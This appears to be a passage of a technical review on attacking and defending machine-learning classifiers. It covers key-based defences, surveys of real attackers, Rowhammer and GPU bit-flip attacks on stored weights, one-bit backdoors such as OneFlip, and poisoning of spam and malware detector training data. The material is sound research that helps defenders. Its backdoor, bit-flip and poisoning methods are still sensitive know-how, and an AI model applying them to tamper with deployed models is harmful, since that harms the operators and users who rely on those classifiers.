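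*SpanKey* (Yan, 2026) uses a key for a different purpose, to stop unauthorised users from getting useful answers out of a network. The system keeps a table of numbers $B$ secret. Each time an authorised user runs the network, the system draws random numbers $\alpha$, computes a key $k = \alpha^{\top}B$, and mixes it into the network's internal calculations. The network is trained to answer normally when the key comes from $B$ and to refuse otherwise. On CIFAR-10, it was 90.3 per cent accurate with a correct key and rejected every picture when the key was wrong.

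Yan then considered a thief who has the weights but not $B$. In a test on handwritten digits, the thief replaced the network's last layer and trained it on 50 labelled pictures. The network then classified 97.9 per cent of digits correctly without any key, compared with 64.8 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Yan does not claim that SpanKey is cryptographically secure. Its weights still contained nearly everything the network had learned, so they were useful to a thief without the key, unlike an encrypted message.

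### When the security rests on the key

A defence that fails once the attacker has the key may still be good, since every cipher fails that way too. AI-Guardian and the inverted pictures had a more serious fault, because attackers could work out the secret from information the inventors allowed them to have. A key works as it does in cryptography if attackers who have the weights, know the method and can query the system still do no better than by guessing, and if a new key makes their old attacks useless. There is some evidence that a new key has this effect for Gmail's classifier. The classifier's resistance to an attacker who has the weights is untested, and many queries may be enough to defeat it.

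The key also makes the inputs that the network gets wrong harder to find without removing them, and the network behind the key may be as fragile as the original Magika. A random guess at a 128-bit AES key has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right, but one in five of the altered files got past Gmail's new classifier in the test. An attacker can also keep trying, as with the spam filter that added random numbers to its scores. If each file independently has a 20 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten gets through 89 per cent of the time. A cryptographer would reject a cipher that failed this often, but Google had the more modest aim of stopping Magika from being the weakest part of a system that has other defences.

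A test in which the attackers have the key would show how weak the underlying network is. If the network withstands most attacks even then, the key is an extra layer of protection. If changing 13 bytes is again enough to fool it, the operator is relying on the key and should limit queries and have a spare model ready.

Only operators who can keep the key on their own servers can use this protection. A detector that runs on customers' computers would have to include the key, just as Cylance's antivirus program included the key to its encrypted model. Anyone can still download Google's model from *Magika*, the project's public page. A company that uses this public version to route its customers' files has no secret key to protect it from attackers, who also have the weights.

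## Surveys, incident records and game models: doubts about assuming full knowledge

Because Google had published Magika's weights, anyone able to program a gradient attack had an easy route into Gmail. Many researchers and security engineers doubt that attackers often have such a route, or that they would take it when easier tricks work. Their evidence comes from incident records, surveys of people who build classifiers, and game theory. The disagreement is over how likely a fully informed attacker is and how much effort a defender should put into stopping one. The evidence does not affect the proof that a classifier that survives a fully informed attacker also survives a less informed one with the same powers.

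### Blurred logos and misspelled passwords

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that criminals beat classifiers with simple tricks. Several of them worked for companies that deal with such criminals, including Meta and Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. This is weak evidence by itself, because a defender who never notices an evasion can't report it.

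They then turned to the records of a security company whose phishing detector examines screenshots of web pages for features such as familiar logos and login forms. When the detector is uncertain about a page, it passes the page to a human analyst. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers searched these screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100, after viewing about 4,600. The rest had confused the detector because they differed from its training data, for instance by showing a new logo.

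The 100 pages used fairly crude methods. The phishers changed the look of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20 and left out the company's name on 16. One page misspelled "Password" as "Passwrd". Some pages used more than one method, so the published counts add up to 147. Several of the methods stop software from reading the text in a picture, and phishers have used them for decades.

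Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that these methods probably didn't come from gradient computations. They admit they can't be certain, since only the attacker knows how a page was made.

The way they chose the pages is a bigger problem. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, but an attacker with the weights can keep altering a page until the detector classifies it as harmless with high confidence, much as Skylight Cyber altered a hacking tool to get it past Cylance's antivirus model. A phishing page altered in this way would never have reached the analysts. The researchers also picked out the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed changes too faint to see. The records are good evidence that many phishers use simple tricks, but they don't show how many use better ones.

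Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which competitors altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The competitors could see the detectors' scores but not their weights. Four teams got every page past every detector.

| Place | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|
| First (two people) | 320 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 41 |
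| Third (one person) | 608 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 42 |

Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by the number of queries, and the winners used the fewest. But they may have spent far more time working than the person who came third, and the fourth team probably automated most of its queries. In a similar malware contest in 2020, the winners hid each malicious program inside another file, which got all their samples past every detector, including the one that won the defence prize.

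The contests support the view that attackers often don't need the weights. But they are a poor argument for relying on secrecy, because the organisers kept the weights secret and attackers still beat the detectors.

The records also don't show what attackers will do next. Phishers blur logos because it works. If the company trains its detector to recognise blurred logos, phishers will look for the next easiest method, just as spammers did when filters improved. That may not be a gradient attack, but how difficult such an attack is still matters, and the difficulty can change. TrustedSec claims that language models have sharply reduced the skill needed to reverse-engineer a security product. If that is correct, records from July 2022 are a poor guide to the present.

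### Knocking over the stop sign

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues complained that research on defences no longer reflected what real attackers do. They counted well over fifty papers that used much the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture, may change it only slightly, and wins if the classifier labels it wrongly. They looked for a real product whose attackers had to make undetectable changes, and found none.

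The papers' most common example was a stop sign altered to fool self-driving cars. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every make of car. Carmakers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because wind can knock them down.

An attacker may not need to change the input. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. Any classifier that makes mistakes is vulnerable to this, and many defences increase that vulnerability by raising the error rate on ordinary inputs.

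They also tested a well-known defence for handwritten digits that nobody had broken under its own rules. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle and position, leaving the digit readable, and repeated this until the classifier made a mistake. The attack took a median of six attempts and used no information about the weights, architecture or training data.

These examples count more against limiting attackers' changes than against assuming full knowledge. The defence for digits failed because its designers had considered only small changes. Drichel and colleagues set no such limit on changes to domain names, and white-box access led them to the hyphen rule, which is as simple as drawing a line across a digit.

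Gilmer and colleagues questioned the assumption of full knowledge in some settings. For example, a social media site might ban a user who tries to upload a forbidden picture, so an attacker may get very few attempts. They recommended studying simple attackers first, reasoning that a classifier must withstand random changes before it can withstand a white-box attacker who can make the same changes. This is sensible advice for a team with little time, because if random changes defeat a classifier, a white-box attacker could too, and the team can postpone the more demanding white-box test.

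### What practitioners say

Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. When asked which attack on machine learning would do the most harm, ten organisations chose poisoning, six chose theft of the model, and only two chose adversarial examples. One security analyst worried more about targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic".

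Only five of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of such attacks, so their answers probably reflect what they had heard about more than what attackers do. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning ranked first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to post abuse. The researchers did not ask how much outsiders could learn about the organisations' models.

Concern also seems to depend on training. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) found that people with a background in security were more concerned about these attacks, but found no clear link between concern and a background in machine learning. They surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a cybersecurity conference, so this is weak evidence. But a larger survey also found that people who knew more about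 attacks on machine learning were more concerned about them.

For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning. Of the rest, nine gave no usable details, six described data breaches, and four described other security problems, such as criminals using the company's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

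Three of the five attacks were evasions and two were poisonings. Two of the evasions were mistakes by self-driving cars, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. In the third, job seekers spammed a recruitment system. In one of the poisoning cases, workers hired to label training data feared that automation would replace them, and stalled or sabotaged the work.

Like the incident database, this survey covers only attacks that someone noticed. Only 15 of the 139 respondents worked in IT security, and many of the others may have had classifiers that nobody had much reason to attack. One respondent, asked about a different kind of attack, described users who tested comments to see which ones triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they learned. These users were studying the classifier systematically without gradients.

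The most direct evidence about access comes from a second survey. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could see of their systems and what outsiders could submit to them.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot access the model | 75.5% |
| The model is public | 7.7% |
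| Outsiders can submit inputs | 39.5% |
| Outsiders can see the outputs | 49.1% |
| White-box evasion is possible | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion is possible | 34.6% |

The researchers worked out the last two rows from the other answers. White-box evasion requires access to the model and a way to submit inputs, whereas black-box evasion does not require model access. By this count, about eight times as many systems were open to black-box evasion as to white-box evasion. The researchers concluded that academic threat models often give attackers too much information.

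The survey is good evidence that most attackers do not start with the weights, but it probably understates how many could get them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could report only the forms of access they knew about. Cylance had encrypted its model, so before Skylight showed otherwise, one of its engineers could honestly have said that outsiders had no access. The questionnaire also grouped clients with employees rather than with outsiders, so a respondent whose model ran on customers' computers may have answered that outsiders could not access it.

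Nearly half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) started from someone else's model and trained it further, so attackers may be able to practise on the original, as they can with Llama Guard. Only 13.7 per cent of the respondents' companies were in cybersecurity, so the figures may not represent malware detectors or spam filters. Shannon's argument was about the long run, and a survey can't establish how long a secret will last.

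### When hiding a choice helps

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses game theory to measure the value of keeping secret whether an image classifier is hardened. The defender either hardens the classifier, for instance with adversarial training, or leaves it undefended. The attacker does not have the classifier's weights and must build the attack on a substitute model.

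Researchers tested nine transfer attacks on a collection of 181 models, using 18 as substitutes and the rest as targets. On average, attacks worked better when the substitute and target were both hardened or both undefended. Hardened models misclassified 12.3 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and an attack called VNI-FGSM raised this to 15.7 per cent with an undefended substitute and 29.5 per cent with a hardened one. Against undefended models, the same attack reached 85.6 per cent with an undefended substitute and 29.8 per cent with a hardened one. An attacker therefore gains by knowing whether the defender's model is hardened.

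The next table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassified under the same attack. A higher share means a more successful attack.

| | Undefended target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended substitute | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened substitute | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In the first case, the defender reveals whether the target is hardened. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. The attacker uses a substitute that matches the target, and gets 58.16 per cent if both are undefended and 36.41 per cent if both are hardened. The defender should therefore harden the target.

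If the defender hides the choice, neither player sees the other's move. An attacker who expects a hardened target will use a hardened substitute, but an undefended target would then do slightly better, at 34.84 per cent. The defender can't use an undefended model every time, because the attacker would change substitutes and get 58.16 per cent. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here it requires both players to choose at random. If the defender uses an undefended model with probability $q$, the attacker does equally well with either substitute when

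$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q).$$

This gives $q \approx 0.215$, and both sides then equal about 36.07 per cent. Hiding the choice therefore saves the defender 0.34 percentage points.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on both sets of pictures. Hiding the choice helped in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the others. When they let the attacker choose among the nine attacks as well, hiding the choice helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. By comparison, hardening the model in the example above helped by nearly 22 points even when the attacker knew about it.

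Even this small benefit doesn't require a secret policy. The defender could announce that 21.5 per cent of models will be undefended and hide only the result of the random draw. The attacker would still get 36.07 per cent with either substitute. Fenaux and colleagues did not include this option, because the defender in their Stackelberg game must commit to one kind of model. The option fits Kerckhoffs's principle, with the random draw as the key, but this key leaves the attacker with only about 0.75 bits of uncertainty. An attacker who can submit two versions of a picture, one made with each substitute, doesn't have to guess.

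The experiments also give good reason to test against informed attackers. Earlier studies had measured transfer attacks using only undefended substitutes. On CIFAR-10, the best of the nine attacks raised the error of hardened models by 4.61 points with an undefended substitute, but by 17.19 points with a hardened one. Testers who assumed that attackers would not adapt to the defence had underestimated the damage by a factor of almost four.

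### Secrecy and the cost of defence

A company can test a classifier against attackers who have full knowledge of it and still keep the weights private. In the tests of SHIELD, this secrecy helped considerably. An owner would be foolish to give up this benefit without good reason, but it lasts only while the weights remain secret.

Secrecy can help more in a system with several defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that Facebook uses against spam. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too quickly. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of classifier that researchers usually attack. A spammer can't tell which layer blocked a post, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. Finding a weakness in the content classifier by trial and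 error is therefore slow, and the attempts may get the account banned. A white-box test of that classifier alone would exaggerate the danger to Facebook as a whole.

An anonymous reviewer of the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues worried that it might encourage bad defences. The reviewer accepted defences designed for attackers who can only send queries, but not defences that work only because attackers don't know what the defender is doing. Apruzzese and colleagues agreed with this distinction and replied that they objected only to reviewers who reject a paper merely because its attacker lacks perfect knowledge, when such an attacker is likely in practice. This view conflicts little with the argument from Kerckhoffs's principle, as long as the defender says which attacker the security claim covers.

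Their argument about cost is stronger. They advise defenders to estimate how likely an attack is from what it would cost the attacker and what it would earn, then to weigh the likely damage against the price of a defence. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed from four leading security conferences, 27 per cent did not mention cost. Only 5 per cent ran experiments on malware, phishing or network intrusions, while 63 per cent used images.

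Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point in a Twitter discussion that they reproduce. He asked why adversarial examples should get priority when many existing attacks already got past detectors. In his view, the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces many different working files with no common feature by which Sophos could block them all, rather than the calculation that finds an adversarial example. This is a good reason to expect few such attacks today, but it also means that the cost could fall sharply once somebody shares a working tool.

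A defence has a price even if nobody attacks. Suppose that hardening a classifier raises its error rate on ordinary inputs by $a$ and lowers its error rate on attacked inputs by $b$. If a share $q$ of all inputs are attacks of the kind it was hardened against, and all errors are equally harmful, hardening reduces the total number of errors only when

$$q > \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

If hardening adds 2 percentage points of error on ordinary inputs and removes 38 on attacked ones, it reduces total error only when more than 5 per cent of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues give a real comparison of image classifiers in which the threshold was 7.1 per cent. Gradient attacks probably make up a far smaller share of inputs at most services. However, one missed piece of ransomware may do much more harm than one wrongly blocked email, which would lower the threshold. The share of attacks can also rise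 once criminals learn that a classifier is easy to fool, so last year's share is not a safe basis for deciding whether to harden it.

This calculation applies to installing a defence, not to testing for a weakness. A white-box test takes staff time and computing power, but it does not make the classifier worse in ordinary use. The phishing-detection company could reasonably run one, learn that a gradient attack defeats its detector, and still fix the detector's errors on blurred logos first.

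## Experiments on altering a deployed model by bit-flips

If the phishing-detection company ran a white-box test, the testers would alter web pages and leave the detector unchanged. Read-only access excludes attackers who alter the detector itself. A bit-flip attack alters the detector by changing individual bits of its stored weights, and an attacker may be able to do this without permission to write to the memory that holds them.

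### How reading memory can change it

A deployed classifier keeps its weights in main memory or a graphics card's memory. In the common 32-bit format, each weight has one bit for its sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the size of the number, and 23 for its digits. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) shows what flipping one bit can do to a weight of 0.75. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.75, flipping the lowest exponent bit gives 1.5, and flipping the highest gives $2.5 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the last digit bit changes the weight by less than a ten-millionth.

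Many operators save space by rounding the weights to 8-bit integers, which is called quantisation. A bit-flip can still change such a weight a lot, as when 85 became −43 in the earlier example, but it cannot make the weight extremely large.

Operating systems normally stop one program from writing to another's memory, but Rowhammer gets around this. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell and arrange the cells in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. If a program reads certain rows of its own memory fast enough, it drains charge from the rows next to them, and some bits there flip before the next refresh. Those rows may belong to another program. Permission checks don't stop the attack because the attacker reads only memory they are allowed to read.

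*ROBBIN* (2026) puts the share of memory cells weak enough to flip at 0.05 per cent and notes that their positions differ from one device to the next. An attacker therefore can't flip just any bit, and flipping the wrong ones may break a model that the attacker wanted to keep working.

### Thirteen bits out of 93 million

In *Bit-Flip Attack* (2019), Rakin, He and Fan simulated an attacker who could flip any bit of a quantised image classifier. The attacker knew the weights and had a small batch of test images, but not the training data. The attack used gradients to estimate which flips would raise the model's error most.

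On ImageNet, flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in the ResNet-18 network reduced its accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, the level expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 bits at random reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. A larger network, ResNet-50, needed only 11 flips out of 204 million bits.

The comparison with random flips shows how much knowing the weights helps an attacker who can alter memory. Knowing them mattered this much only because quantisation had removed the bits that were easy to exploit. When Rakin and colleagues attacked a version with 32-bit floating-point weights, flipping the highest exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to ruin the model.

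*DeepHammer* (2020) moved the attack from simulation to real memory. Its search skips any bit that the attacker can't flip in the victim's hardware and tries the next most damaging one.

### Graphics cards

Most large models run on graphics cards, whose memory differs from a computer's main memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to flip bits in a graphics card's memory, using an NVIDIA A6000 with error correction switched off. The attacker was an ordinary user who took turns with the victim on the card. The researchers searched four of the card's many memory banks and found only eight bits that would flip.

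The team tried four of the eight bit-flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two hit the highest exponent bit of a weight, and either one cut every classifier's accuracy from between 57 and 80 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The other two hit mantissa bits and barely changed accuracy. The attacker shifted the victim's data by random distances and tried again, up to 50 times, rather than choosing a weight in advance. Eight attempts were usually enough.

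The same tests produced no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, the A100 and a laptop RTX 3080, and the team could not establish why. A card that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to a stronger one. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a much more intense way to disturb the memory. It produced about 114,000 flips per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 for GPUHammer a year earlier, and between 73,000 and 378,000 on three related cards. It still produced none on the newer cards tested or on cards with other types of memory.

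### A backdoor made with one bit

OneFlip, an attack by Li, Meng and colleagues, adds a backdoor to a classifier but leaves it working, because an attacker who ruins a classifier will probably be noticed. The attacker knows the weights, has about 1,000 ordinary pictures, and runs a program on the same machine as the classifier. The team found 22,918 cells that would flip in the ordinary DDR3 and DDR4 memory of two desktop computers.

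OneFlip changes one weight in the network's last layer and designs a trigger, a faint pattern added to a picture, that strongly excites the neuron feeding into that weight. In the team's illustration, the flip raises the weight from 0.75 to 1.5 and the trigger raises the neuron's output from 0.1 to 10. The weight's contribution to the attacker's chosen class is the product of the two:

| | Ordinary picture | Picture with trigger |
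|---|---|---|
| Before the flip | 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 | 10 × 0.75 = 7.5 |
| After the flip | 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15 | 10 × 1.5 = 15 |

If the correct class usually scores about 10, the network gets a picture wrong only when the picture has the trigger and the network has been altered. The experiments gave similar results. The next table shows how often the network put pictures in the attacker's class. The last column is for an attacker who knows the weights but can't change them, and must find one pattern that works on every picture.

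| Pictures | Trigger only | Flip only | Trigger and flip | Best single pattern without a flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 10.2% | 99.96% | 44.2% |
| German traffic signs | 4.6% | 3.3% | 99.4% | 28.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.4% | 1.3% | 99.9% | 34.4% |
| ImageNet | 0.7% | 0.1% | 99.3% | 56.3% |

The 10.2 per cent for CIFAR-10 is not a success for the attacker, because a tenth of those pictures belong to any given class anyway. On average, the flip lowered the networks' ordinary accuracy by 0.06 percentage points, so an operator who measured accuracy would be unlikely to notice it.

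The last two columns exaggerate the advantage of flipping a bit. An attacker who can change only the inputs can usually compute a separate change for each picture, and such attacks fool undefended networks nearly every time. The flip gives the attacker one pattern that anyone can reuse without further calculation.

OneFlip also shows how read and write access to a model's weights reinforce each other. The attacker has to read the weights to choose a bit whose change will go unnoticed and to design a trigger that works with it. The trigger rarely works on the unaltered model, and the flip does nothing until an input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* describes a similar attack on quantised networks.

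### Attackers who don't know the weights

GPUHammer did not need to target a particular weight because the models it attacked were not quantised. In November 2026, Abumandour and colleagues showed that quantised models have a similar weakness. Quantisation stores nearly all of a model's numbers at low precision, but engineers keep a few at high precision to preserve accuracy. These include the biases in image networks, which are constants that each layer adds to its sums, and the numbers that rescale each layer's values in language models. Flipping a bit in one of these high-precision numbers can do great damage, and an attacker who knows the architecture knows which numbers they are.

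Their attack, CoarseHammer, accepts a flip in any bit of these numbers. Suppose each memory cell can flip with probability $p$, and the attacker has examined $m$ pages of memory, each of which could hold the victim's data. The chance of being able to flip one particular bit is about $mp$. If the victim's page contains $k$ bits that would serve equally well, the chance rises to

$$1 - (1 - p)^{mk}.$$

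With one weak cell per hundred million and a gigabyte of memory, $m$ is 262,144, and the chance of being able to flip one particular bit is about 0.26 per cent. If flipping any one of 2,000 bits would be enough, the chance rises to 99.5 per cent. For the six image and speech networks in the study, it was at least 94.8 per cent.

In simulations with memory this resistant, attacks that used the weights to find the best bits never reduced any of the six to guessing, because the hardware could not flip those bits. CoarseHammer reduced models to guessing in up to 84 per cent of runs.

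The team then used an unprivileged program to attack the desktop computer it was running on, which had current software and memory with built-in protection against Rowhammer. In the median attack, the accuracy of four language models fell to 25 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, and ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.1 to 21.6 per cent. In a separate simulation, continuing to train the victim model did not reliably repair the damage.

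Keeping weights secret therefore gives little protection against sabotage. It probably still protects against backdoors like OneFlip's, since CoarseHammer's attacker cannot choose which wrong answers the model gives. This difference matters for a malware detector because one with random output would let some malware through but also block many harmless files, so its owner would soon investigate. None of these experiments attacked a malware or phishing detector, so it is unclear how often random damage would make one classify every file as harmless.

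### Two attackers called white-box

Rakin and colleagues called their attack white-box because it needs the weights, and later work on bit-flips kept the term. A table in *DNN-Defender* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) summarises the usual assumptions. The attacker knows the architecture, the weights and their address in memory, and has a small batch of test data, but has neither the training data nor permission to read or write the victim's memory. The comparison below is between this attacker and the one Drichel and colleagues assumed for their botnet detector.

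| | Botnet detector | DNN-Defender |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the architecture and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Knows where the weights are in memory | Makes no difference | Yes |
| Has permission to write to that memory | No | No |
| Can disturb that memory | No | Yes |
| How the attack works | Changes the input | Changes the weights |

Both attackers lack write permission, but that does not guarantee that their access is read-only. The operating system enforces permissions, and Rowhammer bypasses them by disturbing the electric charge that stores bits in memory. A threat model that excludes bit-flips should therefore say that the attacker cannot change the stored model by any means, as Drichel and colleagues did, giving bit-flips as an example.

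Zhou and colleagues also distinguish a "semi-white-box" attacker, who is unaware of the defence, from a complete white-box attacker, who adapts to it. Only the second is a white-box attacker as this report uses the term.

The shared label can mislead a buyer, because testers who change only the inputs never try the detector with altered weights. Adversarial training doesn't protect against bit-flips either, because it makes only the original weights robust.

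Rakin and colleagues tried flipping one of a network's bits for each batch of images during training, but this did not make the network more robust. They attributed the failure to the number of bits that could be flipped, since some of the 93 million will always remain vulnerable. There are also more than $4 \times 10^{15}$ pairs of bits, so training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible attacks.

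### Error correction, integrity checks and isolation

The protections that do apply either protect the memory itself or limit who can reach it. Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. On the A6000, one byte of check bits appears to protect every 16 bytes. The card can repair one flipped bit in such a group and detect two, but it may mistake three flips for one and change the wrong bit. Turning on error correction would have stopped GPUHammer, whose flips were all isolated. Doing so uses about 6.5 per cent of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent.

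NVIDIA recommended error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer, but GPUThor produces so many flips that some fall too close together for it to correct. In tests on four banks of an A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not repair, and one that went undetected. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it, and an attacker could cause about one an hour. These stoppages are a serious nuisance, but they don't make a classifier give wrong answers.

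However, programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stopped. The team used this interval to take full control of the host computer when a common protection between the card and main memory was off. With the one undetected error, they could do this even with that protection on. Someone with full control of a computer can simply replace the model file. Ordinary server memory is also vulnerable. In *ECC.fail*, Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025) mounted Rowhammer attacks on DDR4 servers with error correction.

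An integrity check compares the stored model with a trusted record of it, such as a hash. A hash covering every stored number would detect even the single bit flip that OneFlip makes, but only if the check runs between the flip and the next important decision. Many published defences save time by checking only part of the model. Abumandour and colleagues note that most cover the weights but not the biases, which CoarseHammer attacks, and that some cover only the bits that a gradient search would pick. DNN-Defender protects such bits by moving them in memory, so it may also leave other bits exposed. In simulation, it kept a small network at 91.7 per cent accuracy through 1,150 attempted flips, whereas 20 flips reduced the undefended network to 10.9 per cent.

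Other checks monitor the model's behaviour. One limits the values inside the network to their normal range, and it left CoarseHammer's success rate unchanged. Another, DeepDyve, compares the model's answers with those of a smaller model. After an attack on both models, it raised an alarm on more than 96 per cent of inputs, compared with 9 per cent normally. It could not restore the right answers, because it responds to disagreement by running the damaged model again. Reloading a clean copy instead would work better. A backdoor that changes almost no ordinary answers would probably set off few alarms until somebody used the trigger.

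Isolation keeps other users' programs out of the memory rows next to the model. According to the CoarseHammer paper, systems that give each program physically separate memory should stop the attack. One of these systems, Citadel, uses 7.2 per cent more memory on average. NVIDIA lets operators divide a card's memory between users or reserve whole cards for one customer. The GPUHammer paper concludes that either arrangement blocks its attack on another user's data, but it did not test this.

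### When an operator can exclude bit-flips

The exclusion is most reasonable for a classifier on a dedicated server whose attackers can only submit inputs. All the attacks above needed a program running on the victim's machine or graphics card. Remote attacks are much harder but not impossible, since researchers have triggered Rowhammer over a network and from JavaScript on a web page. A malware scanner needs more care than a spam filter because it may run suspicious files to see what they do. If it runs them on the machine that holds the classifier, the attacker has a program running on that machine.

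On a shared cloud machine, whether an operator can rule out bit-flip attacks depends on the provider. The operator can do so with some confidence if nobody else's programs share the memory or the card, and with much less if users take turns on a card without error correction. Customers may not be able to switch error correction on themselves. The provider that rented out three of the cards used in GPUThor did not offer the option. An operator who rules out these attacks should state this as an assumption about the provider and check it again when new attacks appear, since the number of flips achieved per gigabyte rose from 16 to 114,000 within a year.

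When an attacker holds a device running the classifier, whether an input-only threat model fits depends on whose device the attacker needs to fool. Buying antivirus software doesn't let a criminal alter the copy on a victim's laptop, so an input-only threat model still fits the first infection. It fits less well once some malware is running on that laptop, because the malware could tamper with the detector to let in more. It doesn't fit a classifier meant to police the device's owner, such as Apple's planned check of photos on people's phones. An owner who controls the software can replace the weights or switch the classifier off without using Rowhammer.

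## Experiments and proofs on tampering with training

An attacker who never touches a classifier's stored weights may still influence what they are, because training computes them from examples that other people supply. Drichel and colleagues excluded this from their threat model along with bit-flips. The exclusion covers three attackers with different aims and powers:

- A saboteur supplies some of the training data and wants to make the classifier useless, for instance by getting a spam filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off.
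- A backdoor poisoner also supplies some of the data, but wants the classifier to work normally until an input contains a trigger that only the poisoner knows.
- A dishonest supplier trains the whole classifier for a customer, and so controls the algorithm, the random numbers and the final weights as well as the data.

### Filters that learn from their attackers

A security classifier needs fresh examples of attacks, and attackers write those examples. This makes tampering with the training data harder to rule out than tampering with the memory of a well-guarded server.

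In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, studied an organisation that regularly retrains the SpamBayes filter on all the mail its users receive. Their attacker could write the body of a message but not its header, and the organisation correctly labelled everything the attacker sent as spam. SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. If $s$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h$ the share of legitimate ones, the raw score is

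$$\frac{s}{s + h}.$$

Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "invoice" occurs in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. The attacker now sends 101 messages that contain "invoice", and the filter learns them as spam. The word then occurs in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.68.

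The whole-dictionary messages mentioned earlier do this to every word at once. When 101 of them were added to 10,000 other messages, making up about 1 per cent of the total, SpamBayes misclassified 36 per cent of legitimate mail. That attack used the 90,000 most common words from online discussion groups, which include slang and misspellings that a dictionary lacks. When the attack messages made up 2 per cent of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other messages combined.

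A less noticeable attack on a spam filter's training targets one expected email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues sent 300 messages containing words that the attacker guessed would appear in the target email. Guessing 30 per cent of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60 per cent of the targets, though they tried only 20.

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that makers of malware detectors face a similar problem. Security companies need millions of programs to train on, and get many of them from services that accept files from anyone. These services label each file by running a pool of antivirus engines on it, so an attacker can choose the file but not the label.

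The attack therefore uses correct labels. The attacker adds a watermark (a particular combination of feature values) to some harmless programs and submits them. The antivirus engines correctly label them harmless, and a detector trained on them learns to associate the watermark with harmless programs. The attacker then adds the same watermark to malware.

Severi and colleagues simulated this with 600,000 labelled Windows programs. When they watermarked 6,000 of them (1 per cent), a detector built from decision trees caught fewer than 3 per cent of the watermarked malware that a clean version had recognised. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average, so a routine accuracy test would not have exposed the backdoor. The watermark used only 8 of the detector's 2,351 features.

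That attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless programs, an assumption that ignores how hard it is to build a program with those values. The team therefore wrote a tool that edits real Windows programs, and found 17 features that it could change reliably. An attacker limited to these features, who could query the detector but not see inside it, still cut detection of watermarked malware to about 45 per cent by poisoning 1 per cent of the data. The edited malware kept working in 61 to 66 per cent of the cases the team checked. In the weakest attack, the attacker had no access to the detector, saw a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous watermark. Detection then fell by about 11 percentage points at 1 per cent poisoning and by about 40 at 4 per cent.

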